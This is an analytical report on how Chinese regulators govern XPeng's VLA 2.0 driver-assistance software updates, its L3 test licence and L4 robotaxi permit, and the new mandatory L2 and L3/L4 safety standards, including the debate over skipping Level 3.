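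Suppose XPeng wants to send VLA 2.0 to a G7 that MIIT approved in 2025. It would first compare the new software with the car's table of main technical parameters. If the table already lists navigation-guided assistance on city streets, and the new model only improves how the car handles those streets, filing the update would be enough.

VLA 2.0 did more than that. XPeng advertised assistance that works without a navigation route, and Monika describes a system that can pull away from a standstill by itself. If either function changed an entry in the table, XPeng would need a product-change permit before it sent the update. Whether either did depends on how much detail the table gives about each function. XPeng could change far more without a permit if the table recorded only "navigation-guided assistance: yes" than if it listed every manoeuvre.

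An update would need a separate permit for automated driving only if the car no longer needed its driver to watch the road. Calling the Ultra trims "L4-capable" does not trigger that requirement, since Caixin's summary describes the software in XPeng's consumer cars as L2. He Xiaopeng has compared the company's goal to taking a lift, with no need for constant supervision. An update that switched on that ability in customers' cars would need the permit, whatever XPeng called it.

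The recall procedure would apply if XPeng were releasing VLA 2.0 to fix a defect, for example because it had learned that the previous software failed to brake for certain barriers. Xiaomi's September 2025 recall shows that inadequate L2 assistance can count as a defect. Whether the recall procedure applies therefore depends as much on XPeng's reason for the update as on its contents, and at first only XPeng knows the reason.

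A new version can also change the car's driving a great deal without adding a function. According to Lei Tech, XPeng used a briefing in August 2026 to describe an updated VLA 2.0 with a 30-second memory, predictions six seconds ahead and about 3.5 times as many parameters as before. (These parameters are the numbers an AI model learns in training, not the technical parameters in MIIT's table.) Such an update might replace most of the software that makes the car's driving decisions and still need only a filing, if no entry in the table changed. This looks like a weakness in the four routes, which are better suited to software built function by function than to a single large model.

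XPeng began sending out that version on 22 September, along with a smaller "Lite" version for the cheaper Max trims, as Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reported. Older cars with two Nvidia Orin-X chips will follow, the first in December 2026 and the rest in early 2027, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA蒸馏版12月首批推送双Orin-X车型* (2026). Engineers had to redesign the underlying software for those chips, which differ from XPeng's own in computing power, memory and response time. Good test results on one chip therefore don't guarantee the same behaviour on the other.

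XPeng's early figures for the Lite version are encouraging but limited. Takeovers per 100 kilometres on small roads fell by 28%, while the average car's distance on city NGP rose by 25%. If both changes applied to the same roads, takeovers per car would have fallen by only 10% (0.72 × 1.25 = 0.90). Fewer takeovers could also mean that drivers were paying less attention. XPeng presents the extra use as a sign that owners like the system, which may be true, but crash figures would be a better measure of safety.

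### From guidance to mandatory standards

The draft that SAMR and MIIT published in August 2025 put some of the April instructions in writing. It would forbid carmakers from sending out updates they had not filed, giving users software they had not fully tested, or using updates to hide defects. Companies that update frequently would face targeted spot checks and special inspections from SAMR, but the draft does not cap the number of updates. This is a smarter way to slow carmakers down than a fixed limit, because a company with good test records has little reason to worry about an inspection.

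Under the draft, SAMR would also investigate inadequate driver monitoring and could treat it as a possible defect, which might lead to a recall. A carmaker that failed to report a crash properly could expect the agency to name it publicly.

IT Home's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other departments* (2025) gives 15 September 2025 as the deadline for comments on the draft, and it is unclear whether the agencies ever issued a final version. Even without a final version, carmakers are bound by several of the draft's provisions, because these restate duties from the February 2025 Notice. The notice does not include the draft's special inspections of carmakers that frequently update their software.

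A mandatory national standard on vehicle software updates took effect on 1 January 2026, eleven weeks before XPeng began releasing VLA 2.0. The notice had already required testing before an update for almost a year when the standard took effect, and a standard for how carmakers update software cannot determine how well a car should handle a roundabout. Gasgoo's article on compliance therefore seems to overstate the effect of this and other new standards when it argues that they ended the industry's habit of launching first and verifying later.

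The standard for L2 systems, GB 47955-2026, deals with that more directly. MIIT began work on it in 2024, before the Xiaomi crash. The ministry finished the draft on 15 April 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), and the national standards authorities approved it on 27 June. The standard is final but will not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). MIIT has also overseen a separate standard for L3 and L4. Its final text was public by September 2026, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

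GB 47955-2026 sets separate requirements for systems that keep to one lane, systems that can change lanes, and navigation-guided systems such as NGP. According to Internet Info Agency, the standard covers intersections, roundabouts and steering around obstacles, and how the car should choose a place to stop when the driver doesn't respond. Carmakers must also record data and train users. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) describes three kinds of check: track tests, road trials and a review of the carmaker's documents.

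According to the Beijing News (新京报), the Chinese standard is more detailed than UN Regulation 171 on where a system may operate and how it must monitor the driver, and it adds track scenarios with set pass criteria. Those criteria are probably the biggest change for XPeng. Under the February 2025 Notice, a carmaker could use its own tests to show that a function was sound if no national standard existed. From January, there will be a common pass-or-fail test for navigation-guided assistance.

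It is less clear how the standard will treat updates to models that MIIT approved earlier. XPeng may be among the first to find out, because its Orin-X owners are due to receive VLA 2.0 Lite both before and after the standard's start date.

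## XPeng's pursuit of Level 3 approval and its turn to Level 4

In February 2025, He Xiaopeng said XPeng planned to take its driving software beyond L2, with a "near-L3" version in the middle of the year and "true L3" software by year-end. More computing power and backup hardware would support the software (Monika, 2025).

XPeng could not have kept that promise through software alone, because customers can use an L3 function only in a model that MIIT has approved with it. XPeng finished 2025 without that approval, holding only a local licence to test L3. Eleven weeks after announcing the licence, He Xiaopeng asked China's legislature to skip L3.

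### From a test licence to a named road

A road-test licence is local permission to try out automated driving on designated roads. Putting an L3 car into use takes a national decision. In November 2023 four ministries (MIIT and those for public security, housing and transport) opened a pilot for L3 and L4 cars. 段 and colleagues describe its steps:

1. A carmaker and the company that will operate the cars apply together. They need the consent of the city where the cars will run and a recommendation from the province.
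2. The four ministries choose among the applicants.
3. The carmaker tests the model in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads, under a plan that MIIT and the police ministry have confirmed.
4. If the model passes, the carmaker applies to MIIT for product admission. MIIT can limit the admission to a certain period and area.
5. The operator registers and insures the cars and runs them on named roads. Geofencing or similar technology must stop the function from switching on anywhere else.

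A local test licence lets a company gather evidence, but it is not one of these steps. The company must still turn its results into a safety case that meets national requirements, as 殷浩楠 and 龚梦泽 (2026) explain in the China Securities Journal article *安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛*. 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026) puts the national total of test licences at more than 20,000, whereas MIIT's first round of L3 admissions covered two models.

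Even in an admitted car, the pilot guidelines require a trained safety operator in the driver's seat to monitor the car and its surroundings while the system is driving, which is close to what an L2 driver does. According to 环球网 (2025), however, drivers of the L3 cars may look away from the road to some extent but may not close their eyes for long, undo their seat belts or leave the seat. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and it is unclear how strictly the operators must watch in practice.

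XPeng was not among the nine groups that the ministries chose in June 2024. *China Approves First Batch of Advanced Autonomous Driving Licenses* (Dou, 2024) lists their carmakers as BAIC BluePark Magna, BYD, Changan, FAW, GAC, Nio, SAIC Motor, SAIC Hongyan and Yutong Bus. That headline is misleading because the groups had not received licences to drive. MIIT stressed that it had only completed the selection (Ma, 2024, *Four ministries collaborate in developing intelligent vehicles*). It is unclear whether XPeng had applied. Provinces could still put forward more applicants after the first deadline, so missing this round did not permanently exclude the company.

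### Two announcements in two days

On 15 December 2025, MIIT gave its first L3 approvals to two electric saloons from carmakers in the pilot. XPeng announced its own L3 licence the next day. This was a different kind of permission, but the timing made the two easy to confuse.

| | Changan Deepal SL03 | BAIC Arcfox Alpha S | XPeng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Product admission | Product admission | Road-test licence |
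| Where it applies | Designated highways and urban expressways in Chongqing | Designated highways and urban expressways in Beijing | Designated highways and expressways in Guangzhou |
| Top speed in L3 mode | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | Not reported |
| Use | Supervised pilot operation | Supervised pilot operation | Testing only |

Both admitted cars must stay in one lane. TechNode reports that the Changan may use its system only in congested traffic, and Wu (2025), in *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*, applies that limit to the Arcfox too. A BAIC official told Wu that the "L3 licences" carmakers had announced earlier were trial permits. That description also fits the L3 licence XPeng announced a day later.

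According to ArenaEV, XPeng secured its permit "immediately" after MIIT's decision. One day is very little time for an application, so XPeng had probably applied earlier. XPeng vice president Yu Tao confirmed that testing had begun and hinted at "surprises" in the first quarter of 2026.

The pilots started small, with Beijing issuing its first L3 number plates to three Arcfox cars on 23 December (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*, 2025). By mid-January, 30 Arcfox cars were using specified expressways around Beijing, and 46 Deepals had covered more than 70,000 km in 19 days in Chongqing, as 李嫒嫒 (2026) reported. That is about 80 km per Deepal per day. Chongqing's authorities (2024) had earlier designated seven expressway sections for the pilot, totalling 88.94 km.

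XPeng was not as far behind as the difference in permits suggests, because Changan and BAIC could not sell their L3 cars to consumers either. Members of the public could only book a ride, 环球网 reported. But Changan and BAIC had each taken a model through MIIT's safety assessment, and there is no public evidence that XPeng had.

### The turn to Level 4

XPeng had been aiming at L4 before it received the L3 licence. In March 2026 He, who is a deputy to the National People's Congress, asked for the law to follow the same route. Internet Info Agency (2026) lists four recommendations:

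- Keep the oversight of L2 stable, skip the "complex L3 transitional phase" and move straight to a policy framework for L4.
- Clarify how owners register L4 vehicles and use them on the road, so that the cars can operate legally nationwide.
- Revise traffic law to include standards of behaviour for machine drivers.
- Let suitable cities try out L4 for private consumers in low-risk settings.

XPeng's L4 permits are for robotaxis. Caixin reported earlier in 2026 that the company had won a permit to test them. On 26 October XPeng announced that it had approval to run an L4 demonstration service throughout Guangzhou. Passengers will need an invitation code at first, according to *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026). XPeng plans to study costs, dispatching and how much each car is used, then supply the technology to partners that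 run their own fleets.

The new licence lets XPeng carry paying passengers, and China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) calls it the last major test before approval for commercial operation. Neither report gives the number of cars or says whether an employee rides in them. Volkswagen's permit was an L3 road-test licence for a joint venture in Hefei, so the headline is wrong to call it driverless.

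The October permit does not let XPeng sell an L4 car. A taxi operator can keep its vehicles inside a service area and withdraw them if something goes wrong, but a private owner will want to drive anywhere. This makes He's recommendation on consumer trials a much bigger request.

### The case for skipping Level 3

He defended the proposal in an interview on 16 April, which Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng responds to autonomous driving route debate* reports. Together with the March recommendations and Caixin's *XPeng Chairman Says China Poised to Leapfrog to Fully Driverless Cars* (2026), it gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

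1. AI has improved so quickly that regulating one level after another is out of date.
2. L3 is a complicated transitional stage. The levels began as technical divisions and took little account of what companies could sell.
3. Software can improve continuously from L2 to L4 as carmakers collect data. The distance between driver interventions should grow from 100 km to 1,000 km and then 10,000 km.
4. L4 needs laws that do not yet exist, including registration rules and traffic rules for machine drivers.
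5. Regulators should therefore leave L2 oversight as it is and work on L4 next.

Gasgoo says Tesla, Baidu and the academic Ouyang Minggao share his view. According to an AI-generated digest of Caixin's article, Zhou Guang, chief executive of the driving-software firm DeepRoute.ai, also thinks L3 adds little to the wider goal.

Jin Yuzhi, a senior vice president of Huawei and head of its car-technology company Yinwang, disagrees and calls L3 an unavoidable bridge to higher levels. Gasgoo reports this view but not Jin's reasons, so the arguments for L3 below are based mostly on how the pilot works.

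Both executives recommend a route that suits their own company, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. The Arcfox uses Huawei's driving system, and in November 2025 Jin announced that Huawei's highway L3 product was about to start its commercial rollout, with internal tests planned in seven cities (轮胎上的印迹, 2026, *我国首批 L3 级自动驾驶车型准入许可公布*). XPeng had no admitted L3 car and was preparing robotaxis.

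#### Handing control back

People need time to take over, and the driver in the Xiaomi crash had only seconds. During a ten-second warning, a car travels 139 metres at 50 km/h and 222 metres at 80 km/h. Taking over is therefore more manageable at the pilot programme's low speed limits, and much harder at ordinary motorway speeds. An L4 car doesn't need the driver to take over within its permitted area, which is a good reason to want L4.

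It is a weaker reason to skip L3, because XPeng's customers would stay at L2 in the meantime. An L3 car has to ask the driver to take over, while an L2 driver may have to intervene without any request. Doing that well becomes harder as the software improves by He Xiaopeng's own measure, the distance driven between interventions. If the software needs help once every 10,000 km, someone who drives 10,000 km a year will intervene about once a year, and few people can stay alert for that long with nothing to do. If L4 for private cars is many years away, several years of very good L2 could be more dangerous than a restricted form of L3.

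Averaging 10,000 km between interventions would not by itself make a car L4 either. A taxi that drove 200 km a day would need help about every 50 days, and a fleet of 1,000 would need it about 20 times a day. That could be acceptable if the cars stopped safely each time, but the ability to stop safely would then matter more than the average distance.

Private L4 cars would still need some handovers, because an owner leaving the permitted area would have to take the wheel at its edge. Unlike an L3 car, an L4 car must be able to stop safely if nobody responds.

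#### Who pays after a crash

Under the pilot rules, insurers pay first after an accident, and the parties share the rest according to fault. The operator pays the automated car's share and can recover money from the carmaker, the software developer or the safety operator if they were at fault. This is more complicated than the common claim, repeated by Internet Info Agency (2026), that responsibility passes from the driver to the carmaker when an L3 system is on. Each car needs at least 5 million yuan of accident liability insurance, five times the ceiling on XPeng's assisted-driving cover.

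These rules depend on having an operator, so they do not settle who would pay for a crash in a privately owned L3 car. This uncertainty has deterred carmakers elsewhere. TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) reports that BMW and Stellantis are stopping or freezing their L3 programmes, citing cost and liability exposure.

L4 would remove one likely dispute, over whether the driver responded in time to a request to take over. An injured person might still have to prove that the car was defective, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court partly addressed this with guidance that keeps product-liability claims available and lets courts order companies to hand over event data, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online legal tracker. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published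 in August, has nine articles on automated vehicles. He was right that traffic law needed work, and lawmakers have started on it before settling the argument about L3.

L3 also has a use that He's argument leaves out. It makes companies liable for their software on a few roads at low speed before they are liable for it across a city. Under He's approach, private drivers would be responsible until L4 arrived.

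#### What the data can show

He's preference for L2 data makes sense for training software, because a large fleet of L2 cars records far more driving than the L3 pilots, in which the Deepals together averaged about 3,700 km a day. The L2 fleet also covers streets where the pilot cars are not allowed to use their L3 systems.

L2 recordings cannot prove that a car is safe without supervision. When the driver brakes, the recording shows that the driver was worried, but not whether the car would have coped. L3 operation might provide some of the missing evidence. Su Linke, who heads software development at Changan's Deepal brand, told 李嫒嫒 that unexpected takeovers in Chongqing had supplied valuable extreme cases. But the safety operators are trained and supposed to be watching, which limits what anyone can learn from this.

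The pilot gives regulators better evidence than ordinary L2 use does. After a crash, the companies must upload video within two hours, generally covering at least the 15 seconds before the crash and the five seconds after it. They must also give the police a report within three working days, and a company that withholds information without good reason may be held liable for the crash.

XPeng can collect evidence about unsupervised driving from its robotaxis instead. It now has permission for an L4 taxi service although it has never had an L3 model admitted, so L3 cannot be a strict requirement for L4 taxis. Jin's claim is more plausible for private cars, whose owners will keep switching between driving and being driven. Even for those cars, L3 looks like a cautious way to learn about the switch, but probably not the only one.

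### One safety standard for both levels

China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, covers both L3 and L4, so regulators have not accepted He's advice to skip L3. MIIT opened the draft for comment from 17 to 24 June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The final version came out on 30 July and will take effect on 1 July 2027, replacing a voluntary standard from 2024. The new standard does not cover automated parking.

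The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human and must not create unreasonable risks for others. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), assessors review the manufacturer's ability to manage safety, examine its safety dossier and have an independent body run confirmatory tests. The car must be able to bring itself to a minimal-risk state when the system has to stop driving. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that L3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

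殷浩楠 and 龚梦泽 give an example of what the dossier involves. A company that says its system recognises stationary obstacles on a motorway at night would have to explain how the sensors do this, which light and weather conditions it simulated, and what happened in track and road tests. Test distance is only one piece of evidence, and there is no minimum. There is also no agreed figure for how safe a "competent and attentive" driver is, so a company's choice of driving data could affect whether it appears to pass.

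During the consultation, a video creator claimed that the standard would require radar on L3 cars and lidar on L4 cars. Such a rule would have been a serious problem for XPeng, which has moved to a camera-based system without lidar. Yu Tao replied that evening, 19 June, that the claim was "fake news" and that the word "lidar" did not appear in the document. Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026) checked the draft and agreed with Yu. The final standard requires neither lidar nor a minimum number of sensors.

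Yu was right about the text, but XPeng still has to show that cameras are good enough. Under the draft, a system had to detect objects up to 9 metres to either side of the car, and farther ahead at higher speeds. It also had to compensate for poor conditions. A company can choose its sensors, but it must explain their range and what happens when they age or are blocked.

The draft did require backups for steering, braking, power and control, so that the car could still reach safety after a single failure. The rumour seems to have come from confusing this with a demand for two kinds of sensor. The requirement matters for XPeng's promises to existing customers, because a software update cannot add a second steering or braking system to a car that lacks one. The standard covers both L3 and L4, so XPeng would still need the safety dossier and the independent tests if it skipped L3.

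### The second round of admissions

On 22 October 2026, Guo Shougang, who heads the MIIT department responsible for vehicle admission, said a second round of the L3 admission pilot was under way (钛媒体, *工信部装备工业一司郭守刚：L3级自动驾驶产品第二批准入试点工作正在进行*, 22 October 2026). He named Changan and BAIC as the companies admitted in the first round but did not name any from the second.

It is therefore not known whether XPeng is taking part in the national pilot. Its Guangzhou licence shows that it has tested L3 but does not place it in the pilot. The other carmakers selected in June 2024 seem more likely candidates, although MIIT may have accepted new applicants since. He Xiaopeng's campaign against L3 makes an application from XPeng seem less likely but doesn't rule one out, since a company can lobby for a different route while using the existing one.
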